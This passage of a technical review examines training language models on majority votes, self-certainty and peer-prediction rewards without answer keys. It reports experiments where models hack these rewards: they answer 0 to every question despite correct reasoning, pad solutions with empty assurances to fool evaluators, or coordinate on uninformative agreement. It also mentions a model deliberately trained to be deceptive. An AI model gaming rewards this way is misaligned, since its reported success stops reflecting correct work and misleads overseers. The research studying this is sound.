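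| Three samples | Probability | Update to logit | Probability × update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 yes | 0.216 | +0.400 | +0.0864 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.432 | +0.267 | +0.1152 |
| 1 yes, 2 no | 0.288 | −0.400 | −0.1152 |
| 3 no | 0.064 | −0.600 | −0.0384 |

The average update is the sum of the last column, +0.048. The two middle rows cancel for every value of p, which leaves

F = p³(1 − p) − p(1 − p)³ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

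At p = 0.4 the formula gives −0.048. If "yes" is correct, the model that starts at 0.6 moves towards the correct answer, and the model that starts at 0.4 moves away from it at the same speed. If "no" is correct, the same updates make the first model worse and the second better. A single vote can go against the more likely answer (at p = 0.6 this happens 35.2% of the time), but the average update always favours it. Subtracting the average reward from each score, as in the calculation with 32 samples near the start of this report, makes the average update two-thirds as large for every p, which slows training without changing its direction.

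The formula also explains how such training can raise accuracy at first. Suppose a model gives its more likely answer 62% of the time on every question, and that answer is correct on 80% of them. A single attempt is then right about 57% of the time. If training makes the model always give its more likely answer, accuracy rises to 80%, even though the more likely answer has not changed on any question. The formula cannot explain why accuracy would later fall far below its starting point.

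### Why every question can drift to one answer

Language models trained this way sometimes end up giving the same answer to everything, and this seems to happen with large sets of training questions more than with small ones. Ding's explanation is that the questions share parameters. In his model, question number i has the logit

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i is a parameter that affects only that question, v is a parameter that affects all of them, and λ (the *coupling*) is how strongly v moves each logit. In a language model, v could stand for anything that shifts many answers the same way, such as a liking for short answers or for a particular number.

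With N questions, each u_i receives only its own question's share of the training, 1/N. The shared parameter receives a contribution from every question. The average change in a question's logit at each update is

η × (F(z_i)/N + λ² × average of F over all questions)

where η is the step size. λ appears squared because each question moves v in proportion to λ, and v then moves each logit in proportion to λ. With 500 questions and a coupling of 0.1, the question's own term has a weight of 0.002 and the shared term a weight of 0.01.

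If the model leans towards "yes" on half the questions and equally strongly towards "no" on the other half, the shared term is zero because the updates cancel. Suppose chance then raises every logit by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6 on the "yes" questions and from −0.5 to −0.4 on the "no" questions. The average update is now +0.067 on the "yes" questions and −0.047 on the "no" questions, or about +0.01 overall, so v moves further towards "yes" and the imbalance grows.

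This feedback works only while the model is undecided. F is largest at a logit of 1.317, where p is 0.79, and shrinks beyond it as the model becomes nearly certain. If the logits start at 2 and −2, the same shift of 0.1 changes the updates to +0.076 and −0.084, so the imbalance shrinks. Whether the model ends up with one answer for everything therefore depends on whether the shared shift grows large enough before sharpening moves the questions out of the undecided range. Sharpening takes longer when there are more questions, because each u_i gets a smaller share of the training. The shared shift's growth rate does not depend on N, so a larger training set gives it more time to grow.

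Ding derives the number of questions above which the shared shift wins:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F\*/F(a)])

- N_c is the critical number of questions.
- δ is the size of the small initial shift that sampling noise produces.
- λ is the coupling.
- *a* is the size of the initial logits, which is the model's initial confidence.
- F(a) is the average update at that confidence.
- F\* is the largest value that F can take, about 0.096.

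δ is hard to know in advance, so Ding simulated the model with random samples and votes. In the simulations, the numerator had to be about 2.6, which means an initial shift must grow roughly thirteenfold before it flips the questions that lean the other way.

With a coupling of 0.1 and an initial logit of 0.5, the model gives its more likely answer 62% of the time. F(0.5) is 0.0576, and ln(0.0962/0.0576) is 0.514, so the critical number is 2.6/(0.01 × 0.514), or about 506. In simulations with these settings, it was 536. This agreement is not an independent test, because 2.6 was itself fitted to such simulations, and separate sets of them gave values between 2.1 and 3.6. In the simulations with too many questions, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

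Halving the coupling roughly quadruples the critical number. Higher initial confidence also increases it. In simulations, raising the initial logit from 0.15 to 1.1 increased the critical number from 189 to 8,740. When every logit started beyond 1.317, no answers changed, even in simulations with over 16,000 questions.

Shared parameters can also protect against collapse. In a network that generalises well, making the model surer of "yes" on one question may make it surer of "no" on another where it already leans towards "no". Ding models this effect with a second coupling. With the settings above, the theory predicts no collapse for any number of questions once this coupling exceeds about 0.044, and none of the simulations with a value above 0.05 collapsed.

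### A test in a small network

Ding then trained small Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to say whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The training briefly used correct answers, then only majority votes.

One design was an ordinary network. The other processed each question twice, the second time with its two halves swapped, and subtracted the second result from the first. The subtraction cancels any change that pushes every answer the same way, so this design has almost no shared coupling. It never collapsed in 168 runs. Ding then added a shared parameter back in, and once it affected a question's logit at least as strongly as the rest of the network did, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. The swapped design also builds in the fact that swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer, which might have helped on its own. But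 the runs with the restored parameter had the same fact built in and still collapsed, which is good evidence that the shared direction is the cause.

Ordinary networks collapsed more often with more questions. In one condition, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions and all six did with 512 or more. Collapse was also more common when Ding made the initial answers less certain.

The theory did less well at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding measured each network's couplings and initial logits before the majority-vote training and used them to simulate the outcome. Across 154 combinations of network, setting and number of questions, the simulation correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse in 71% of cases. Always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The predictions usually ranked risky runs above safe ones, but the average predicted chance of collapse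 was 46%, whereas 71% of runs collapsed. For one confident network, the theory predicted practically no growth in the shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Changes in the couplings during training explain part of the error, but the couplings changed little in the ordinary networks, and the failures there remain unexplained.

As an attempted remedy, Ding added a bonus for balancing "yes" and "no" answers across each batch of questions. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs ended with the networks giving the same answer to every question, but accuracy still fell to about 50%. The networks had learned some other rule that split the questions evenly but was unrelated to the sums.

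Ding's experiments support the claim that shared parameters are a cause of collapse in small networks, but they did not include a pretrained language model. It is still unknown whether the same mechanism explains the failures of large networks.

### Separate agents paid for matching reports

Economists and computer scientists have studied the related problem of paying several people for information that the payer cannot check. In the ESP game, an image-labelling game that Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004, two strangers see the same picture, type words that describe it, and score points when their words match. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, analyse the general form, *output agreement*, in which two agents answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are.

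Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Each agent privately forms a view that is correct 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. If both report honestly, they match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The table gives each agent's average payment, which is the same for both:

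| | B reports honestly | B always says "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reports honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| A always says "yes" | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which neither agent can increase its reward by changing only its own strategy. Honest reporting by both agents is an equilibrium here, because an agent that switches to always saying "yes" reduces its reward from 0.68 to 0.50. Both agents always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, and it gives them a higher reward. This equilibrium is *uninformative*, meaning that the reports contain no information about the questions.

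Two separate agents would have to switch together to reach the outcome with the higher reward. Copies of one model do change together, because they share parameters, but a gradual change may still lower their reward before raising it. Under these assumptions, if each copy ignores the question a quarter of the time and says "yes" instead, they match 63% of the time, which is less often than if they reported honestly. If each does so 60% of the time, they match 71% of the time and get more reward than they would for honest reporting.

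Even the honest equilibrium exists only under certain conditions. For questions with two answers, *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) states that each agent, whatever it has observed, must think the other agent probably observed the same thing. This can fail when one answer is rare. If 90% of the questions have the answer "yes", an agent whose private view is "no" should expect the other agent's view to be "no" only 38% of the time. The agent then gets a higher reward by saying "yes" and withholding its unusual information. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore describes output agreement as a disguised guessing game about the majority opinion.

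Waggoner and Chen prove that agents can always reach an equilibrium in which they report what is *common knowledge* between them, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on. If only one player can recognise a dachshund, both answer "dog" in this equilibrium. Without further assumptions about what the agents know, no payment rule can reliably get them to report anything more specific, and practically every rule also has uninformative equilibria. Waggoner and Chen also show that agents who reason step by step about each other may not reach the common-knowledge answer. When asked to name the more likely of two outcomes, both can end up naming the one they know to be very unlikely.

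### Payments that reward informative agreement

*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) argues that a payment based only on reports can't always make honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose two agents make different observations but, because they started with different beliefs, end up with the same expectations about what others will report. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both agents, so the same report is best for both. Because they observed different things, that report can be honest for only one of them. Designers have responded by using additional information, either about what reports to expect or from the agents themselves.

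Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced *peer prediction* in 2005. It pays an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report, instead of whether the two match. One version of the payment is

ln Pr(other's report | own report) − ln Pr(other's report)

where the designer calculates both probabilities from known facts about the questions and the agents. In the example with 90% "yes" questions, two matching reports of "no" pay 0.39, two of "yes" pay 0.06, and a mismatch costs 0.18. An agent whose private view is "no" now expects 0.037 for saying so and −0.036 for saying "yes", so honesty pays again if the other agent is honest.

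Two agents can still earn more by always giving the same answer than by reporting honestly. They earn 0.06 each time if both always say "yes" and 0.39 if both always say "no", while an honest pair averages 0.013. This happens because the designer's probabilities are based on honest reports. If they are instead based on the agents' actual reports, a constant report is fully predictable, both logarithms are zero, and the agents earn nothing. Honest agents then earn, on average, the *mutual information* between their reports, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. *Water from Two Rocks* (2018) designs a payment with this property for agents who report probability forecasts. The designer must know the prior probability of each possible true answer, and the agents' information must be independent once the true answer is fixed.

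In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used many questions instead of known probabilities. In its basic form, their rule pays 1 when two agents agree on the same question and subtracts 1 when their reports on two different questions match. With evenly split questions, the honest agents in the payoff table earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, and agents who always say "yes" earn 1 − 1 = 0. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) describes such rules as reducing the payment for agreement that is unsurprising given the agents' other reports.

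The rule assumes that the questions are statistically alike and that agents cannot coordinate on an irrelevant feature. If both agents say "yes" whenever a question has an even number of words, they always agree on the same question and agree half the time on different ones, which earns 0.5. Ding's networks failed in much the same way. The bonus for balanced answers stopped them from always giving the same answer, but they followed an irrelevant rule instead.

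Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, asks each agent for its own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the agents predicted, and it also rewards accurate predictions. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by the geometric average of its predicted shares. Suppose the true answer to a question in the 90% "yes" example is "no". In a large group of honest agents, 80% say "no", but on average they predicted about 34%, so "no" scores ln(0.80/0.34), or about 0.85. "Yes" scores −1.17. If everyone always says "yes" and predicts that everyone will, "yes" scores ln(1/1) = 0.

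This method works best with many agents and assumes that they share the same prior beliefs. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) explains that related methods for small groups also assume shared prior beliefs, and that two agents have the same expectations about others' observations if and only if they have observed the same thing. An agent's prediction can then reveal whether it reported its observation honestly.

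### Peer prediction with language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) used the principle behind Prelec's method, that an answer is more credible when it is more common than expected. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction as a training signal. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the gain in log-probability, as in the peer prediction formula above.

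Qiu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had been deliberately trained to be deceptive. They scored many answers using peer prediction, then trained the model on 120,000 pairs to favour the higher-scoring answer in each. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters and no special training. In a separate comparison, asking a model directly to judge answers did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size.

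This is encouraging evidence that a weak model can provide a useful signal without knowing the answers. But Qiu and colleagues fixed the pairs before training began, so the model being trained could not try new answers and learn which ones raised its score. It could do so under a method that rewards new answers throughout training. If the expert's probabilities stay fixed, models could then raise their scores by coordinating. For example, if the expert gives a strange phrase a probability of 0.001 at first and 0.9 after seeing it once, the phrase would score ln(900), or about 6.8.

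Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, and the one with the highest reward, if all the models share prior beliefs and the experts report accurate probabilities. In an equilibrium, no model can gain by changing its answers alone, but several might gain by changing theirs together. A second theorem drops the shared beliefs but needs many participants and experts. Suppose one answer can change the log-probability of another by at most 1, and two models' log-probabilities for the same answer can differ by at most 1. For a question with four options, the theorem then requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% probability that no model gains more than 0.1 by lying. This number is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may also work. The training experiment used four participants.

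In these theorems, a model is honest if it reports the answer it privately holds, whether or not that answer is correct. Models trained on similar data may share a misconception. Each model's wrong answer then helps to predict the others', so an honest mistake can still earn a high score.

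## Experiments that reward language models for agreement or confidence

According to the sharpening theorem, majority-vote training eventually makes a model certain of whichever answer it initially preferred. Real training runs stop after several hundred updates, and by then accuracy has often risen substantially.

### Gains without an answer key

TTRL trains a model on test questions, using labels the model produces by voting among its own answers. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reran it on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, from 33.1% to 52.3% on AMC, an easier competition, and from 59.1% to 80.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training on the true answers to the same questions gave 62.7% on AIME, 82.6% on AMC and 90.8%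 on MATH-500, but these scores are a ceiling rather than a fair comparison, because that model trained on the answers to its own test. In the AIME run, agreement among the model's answers soon reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125 without falling.

Intuitor, another method from 2025, uses the self-certainty reward defined in the previous section. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared this reward with others by training Qwen3-8B-Base on 7,500 questions from MATH, the dataset behind MATH-500. Accuracy on AMC problems rose from 20.9% to 50.8% with self-certainty, 49.1% with majority voting and 54.2% with true answers. Shafayat and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training on mathematics, on 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems. Majority voting roughly doubled the model's accuracy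 on separate test questions, matching the best accuracy reached by training with labelled answers.

The votes can also come from a discussion. *Internalizing Self-Consistency in Language Models* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) describes Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), in which copies of a model exchange arguments about a question. The model then trains to favour the reasoning that led to the majority's answer over reasoning that led to minority answers. The paper reports gains of up to 23.7% in a single model's accuracy on MATH. The reward is still agreement, since it does not use an answer key. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) also trains models that discuss a question over several turns, but a verifier scores the correctness of their answers, with extra credit for discussion that corrects mistakes. Agents trained this way have no reason to agree on an answer that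 the verifier will mark as wrong, so MAPoRL's results are evidence about training on discussion, not about rewarding agreement.

Some of the gains from agreement and confidence rewards may come from learning to format answers rather than from better reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, majority-vote training raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 27.8% to 89.8%. But before training, the model had already scored 72.4% on MATH-500, which is much harder. A model that can solve the harder problems can presumably solve most of the easier ones, so it was probably failing to present its GSM8K answers in the required form.

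He and colleagues found stronger reason to doubt that better test scores early in a run mean a model's own votes are teaching it correct answers. They picked 32 questions on which a model's most common answer was wrong but had over 40% of the votes, then trained the model on its own votes. After 100 steps, none of the voted labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved.

### What happens when training continues

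Shafayat and colleagues' third training set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder competition problems. The majority-vote model's accuracy on the test questions at first rose as fast as that of the model trained on true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the other model's final performance, and then fell sharply, while the other model kept improving. As accuracy fell, the reward and the majority-vote model's KL divergence from its starting point both jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by much the same final answer to every question. On the easier MATH problems, the collapse came only after more than two passes through the data.

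To test whether different settings would prevent this decline, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the DAPO problems. For each of five rewards, they varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples per question and strength of the KL penalty. Accuracy eventually declined with nearly every setting. When they combined the settings that had delayed the decline most, the model still collapsed at around step 1,000, after about four passes through the questions.

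The collapse looked different under different rewards:

- The probability of the whole response is a product of token probabilities, so it falls with every extra token. Models trained on it wrote very short answers.
- The two entropy rewards average over tokens, and repeated text is highly predictable. Models trained on them padded their answers with repetition.
- Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within a single pass through the data.

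The ranking does not hold for every model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and science questions. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every case. With majority voting as the reward, only a model with extra mathematical training kept its gains.

Rahman and colleagues also describe the outputs of one collapsed model, Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained on science questions with majority voting. It improved for a time, then began to collapse after step 500. When asked at step 846 how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it correctly derived 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its samples agreed, so it earned the full reward both times. Zhang and colleagues report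 a very similar case, in which a model trained on majority votes works out that 109 + 33 = 142 and then gives the sum as 0.

These models could still solve the problems. The vote counts only final answers, so the reward did not depend directly on the reasoning, which could stay sound while the final answer became useless. A researcher who read only the reasoning in Rahman and colleagues' examples would have thought the model was doing well. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, the reasoning had broken down too.

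### Wrong labels and moving labels

The collapse could occur because voted labels can be wrong or because they can change as the model changes. Several experiments help separate these two possible causes.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested how wrong labels affect majority-vote training in three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In ordinary training, accuracy rose and then fell steeply. When a program checked each voted label against the true answer and excluded questions with wrong labels from the update, accuracy stayed stable. In the ordinary runs, the share of correct labels shrank steadily before accuracy fell, so the model was learning from its own errors and then producing more of them.

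This is good evidence that the collapse requires wrong labels, but it doesn't show which kind matters. Leaving out wrong labels removes both the reward for mistakes on individual questions and the reward for answering 0 to everything, because the program discards every question where 0 wins the vote but is wrong. Since the procedure needs a full answer key, researchers can use it to diagnose the problem but not to fix it.

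To test the effect of labels that change during training, Shafayat and colleagues took one set of votes from the model before training and used those labels throughout. Many of the labels must have been wrong, but training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the ordinary method's. Rahman and colleagues started from true answers and replaced a share of them with the model's most common wrong answer. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, but Llama models in those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong. With fixed labels, a model that answers 0 everywhere earns almost nothing, because the labels differ from question to question and do not change with the model.

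Together, these experiments suggest that collapse occurs only if the labels are wrong and can change during training. This is an inference across papers, since no experiment varied the two conditions separately on the same model.

The number of training questions also affects whether a model hacks the reward. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions, always for 600 steps with 32 questions per step. Performance remained stable with 32 or 128 questions, but the model hacked the reward with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 questions with three random seeds, all three runs with 32 questions stayed stable and all three with 512 failed. Repetition can't have caused the failures, because the model saw each question 600 times in the set of 32 and only about once in the set of 16,384. Ding's model of shared drift predicts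 this pattern.

According to He and colleagues, training stays stable on a small set of questions because it changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training questions, was 0.057, about half as much as with 512 questions. Shafayat and colleagues suggest a simpler reason why accuracy stayed high after training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, which is that the reward stops changing the model once all the samples for each question agree. These explanations could both be true. However, the boundary between 128 and 512 questions comes from one model and one source of questions. Rahman and colleagues' math model remained stable on 1,024 questions, though they had used true answers to remove any question that the model always or never got right.

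He and colleagues also trained the model on one problem at a time, for 25 problems, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. They then trained on six problems where the best-rewarded sample was mostly wrong, and the model learned to solve two other problems that it had never trained on. These were the same two that had changed from wrong to right earlier, so they were already close to being solved. The result shows that training on one question can make a model more certain of its answer to another, but not how often that helps.

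### Repairs that keep the reward internal

The simplest fix is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174) with their true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled sample was enough to choose a good stopping point. The model keeps its early gains but cannot improve further with this method.

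They had more success with easier questions. When they kept only the third of the DAPO problems that the starting model found easiest, training continued for three passes without the usual collapse, and accuracy approached that of labelled training on all the problems. This worked whether they chose the easy questions by the true success rate or by the size of the majority, which needs no answer key. Choosing by majority size removes many of the wrong labels, because a large majority is more likely to be correct, but it also removes the questions a model has the most to learn from.

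Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of making the labels harder to manipulate. In the first, another model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to one version becomes the label for the other. In the second, the votes come from a *teacher*, a running average of the model's past parameters, which therefore changes much more slowly than the model in training. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures for Qwen3-4B-Base, in per cent.

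| Reward | MATH-500, trained on MATH | GSM8K, trained on MATH | MATH-500, trained on DAPO | GSM8K, trained on DAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 71.2 | 26.2 |
| True answers | 78.6 | 89.8 | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| Self-certainty | 71.6 | 71.8 | 68.4 | 44.8 |
| Majority vote | 77.4 | 90.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 |
| Vote on rephrased question | 78.8 | 91.3 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Vote of slow teacher | 78.0 | 88.9 | 77.8 | 91.9 |

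Rephrasing kept training stable on MATH but not on DAPO, where the model still collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the MATH questions are easier to reword in varied ways. A more basic limit is that rephrasing catches a model whose answers depend on the wording, but not one that answers 0 to everything, since that model gives the same answer however a question is worded.

The slow teacher remained stable on both datasets. At the start of training, it keeps 99% of its old parameters at each step, so half of its original content is gone after about 69 steps. By the end it keeps 99.99%, and the same change would take nearly 7,000 steps. For much of a run of a few hundred steps, the teacher is therefore close to a fixed model, and training on fixed labels was already known to be stable. Letting the teacher change did help. Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO scored 88.4% on GSM8K with a frozen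 teacher and 94.0% with a moving one. It would take much longer runs to find out whether the teacher eventually follows the model into collapse.

Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions on which the model's samples contain very few different answers, and they weight the votes by the model's confidence. Together these changes raised accuracy from 52.3% to 56.5% on AMC, but only from 22.1% to 23.5% on AIME 2024, a gain of less than half a problem. Few different answers can mean premature agreement or real knowledge, and the penalty applies to both.

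### How many true answers are enough?

If purely internal rewards fail, adding a few trusted answers might keep them tracking the truth. Two papers from 2026 reach quite different conclusions about how many are needed.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) based the reward on the model's judgment of its own answer instead of a vote. The model solves a GSM8K problem and is then asked "Is the answer correct?" about its solution. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". With this reward, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as when it was trained with the true answers. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to fill its solutions with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer",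 or to repeat its final answer many times.

A panel of four evaluators (the model itself and three frozen models from other developers) did not prevent this. The reward became smoother, but the model found phrases that most of the panel accepted. Agreement among the evaluators failed because they all rated confident language too highly, just as Condorcet's theorem fails when voters are not independent.

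Rentschler and Roberts then showed the evaluator the true answer on a small share of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable when the share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

Wang and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with majority voting on the DAPO problems. They supplied true answers for a random 20% of the questions and used majority votes for the rest. Training still collapsed, and the scores were hardly different from those with no true answers. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over six sets of mathematics problems. CARE is Wang and colleagues' own method.

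| Labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers on a random 20%, votes on the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with true answers on 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers on all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. GSM8K is much easier than DAPO, so the model's own judgements were more often right to begin with. The size of the rewards may also matter. If empty assurances raise the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99, the logarithmic reward rises by about 0.1. If an evaluator that can see the true answer gives a wrong solution a probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9. If this happens on just 1% of problems, it lowers the average reward by about 0.07, nearly as much as the assurances add. Wang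 and colleagues' training rescales the rewards on each question to a common spread, so large penalties on the questions with true answers can't outweigh the gains on the others. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Wang and colleagues found that the choice of questions matters more than their number. For every question, they calculated how far each response's rescaled reward was from the average, first using the voted label and then using the true answer. They called the distance between the two lists of values the *corrective advantage gap*. Suppose five of eight responses share a wrong answer. If the other three are all correct, training on the voted label rewards the wrong responses and penalizes the correct ones, and the gap takes its largest possible value, 5.7. If none of the eight is correct, training on the true answer would not change the model, and the gap is 2.8. A true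 answer is therefore most useful when the correct response narrowly loses the vote.

Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so CARE trains two small networks to predict the gap. The first estimates whether a voted label is reliable, and the second estimates the gap for questions whose labels seem unreliable. CARE requests true answers for the questions with the largest predicted gaps and drops the other unreliable ones. With 20% of the true answers, the 8-billion-parameter model came within one point of training with all of them.

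Dropping questions seems to be an important part of this. On these problems, when Wang and colleagues trained models only on the 20% of questions with true answers, the models did better than when they also trained on voted answers for the other 80%. This held however the researchers chose the 20%.

### External checks and scored confidence

He and colleagues argue that the lasting solution is a reward from outside the model, such as a program that runs code or a proof checker. Such a tool does not become less reliable as the model improves. Their experiment tests a weaker version of this idea. In the Countdown puzzle, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, which is harder than checking a proposed solution. A program could check solutions perfectly, but they had the model check its own and used its judgments as the reward.

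Rewarding the model with its own verdicts worked better than an entropy reward for both models tested. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but then recovered and matched the true result more than half the time, while real performance kept rising. The untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. A version trained to follow instructions learned with both, and rose from above 60% to over 80%. Rentschler and Roberts' model also judged its own work and collapsed, so self-checking is not safe in general. Arithmetic may suit it because persuasive language can't change what an expression equals.

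Confidence can also be a sound target if the reward compares it with the truth. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask a model for an answer and a stated confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

- (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − (*q* − the same 1 or 0)²

If an answer has a 0.6 probability of being correct, a model that states a confidence of 0.6 receives an average reward of 0.36, while one that states 1 receives only 0.2. In general, a model maximizes its average reward by stating the true probability *p*, which yields *p*². Without the first term, which rewards correctness, a model could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0 and receive the highest possible reward. The paper reports much better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

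A reward of this kind can also teach a model when to decline to answer. If declining earned 0.25, answering would earn more on average only when *p*² was above 0.25, that is, when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. The model could still decline too often, which can make it look accurate on the few questions it attempts. This training requires known correct answers, which agreement and self-certainty rewards were meant to make unnecessary.

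### What small models trained on mathematics can show

Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and most of the training questions are mathematical. Because the models are small, researchers can repeat runs, vary one setting at a time and keep training long after accuracy has peaked. This has produced strong evidence, from several independent groups, that agreement can rise while accuracy falls.

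It is much harder to predict when a given model will collapse. In He and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.1-8B had collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a version of the Qwen model that had already trained on long reasoning examples did not collapse during its run, so their claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong. A model's family doesn't determine the outcome either. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse under majority voting in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it improved from 39.2% to 46.8% on MATH-500 after training on MATH.

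Rahman and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier training determines whether majority-vote training works. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on about 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Majority-vote training then raised its test accuracy substantially, but not when the model had been fine-tuned on the same problems without the reasoning. Before these changes, Llama models had often reached correct answers through steps that did not support them, and the worked examples made their reasoning more consistent with their answers. An agreement reward thus seems to work best on a model that has already learned the subject from supervised examples.

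These experiments don't show what would happen to a much larger model. It might collapse later, because its majority answers are more often right, or sooner, because it finds shortcuts more easily. How a model collapses also depends on the subject. A mathematical answer is usually a short string, so a model can easily give the same one, such as 0, in every sample. On open-ended questions, its samples would have to agree in some other way, such as by always being vague, which an automatic check would be less likely to detect.

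### Searching a model for consistent beliefs

Related work uses consistency and confidence to find out what a model already represents as true, without changing the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced *Contrast-Consistent Search* in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and record the model's internal activations for both. They then train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations and gives each statement a probability. Its loss for a pair is

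- (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident about one of them. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The calculation doesn't use the true answers. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average 4% more accurate than the models' direct answers, and they stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give false answers.

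Many features besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that any feature that divides questions into two groups can give a loss of zero. For example, a probe can give the "yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "no" statement 0 whenever the question contains the word *banana*, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The probe is then perfectly consistent and confident, but its output doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

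The proof covers every possible probe, but a real one can use only what is easy to read from the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added one of two irrelevant words at random to prompts about film reviews, and the probes often separated the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were positive. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to find Alice's opinion. The method finds the most prominent consistent feature, which is sometimes the truth. Training on agreement has the same weakness, and it can also make the wrong feature more prominent over time.

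*Internal Coherence Maximization*, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), searches for labels instead of a probe. It starts with a few random labels and changes them step by step to increase a score. The score is higher when the model can predict each label from the others, and lower when labels contradict each other, as when two different answers to the same sum are both marked correct. Without the penalty for contradictions, giving every example the same label would score well, because each label would be easy to predict. The penalty is meant to prevent this, as a fixed label or a true answer does in the training experiments.

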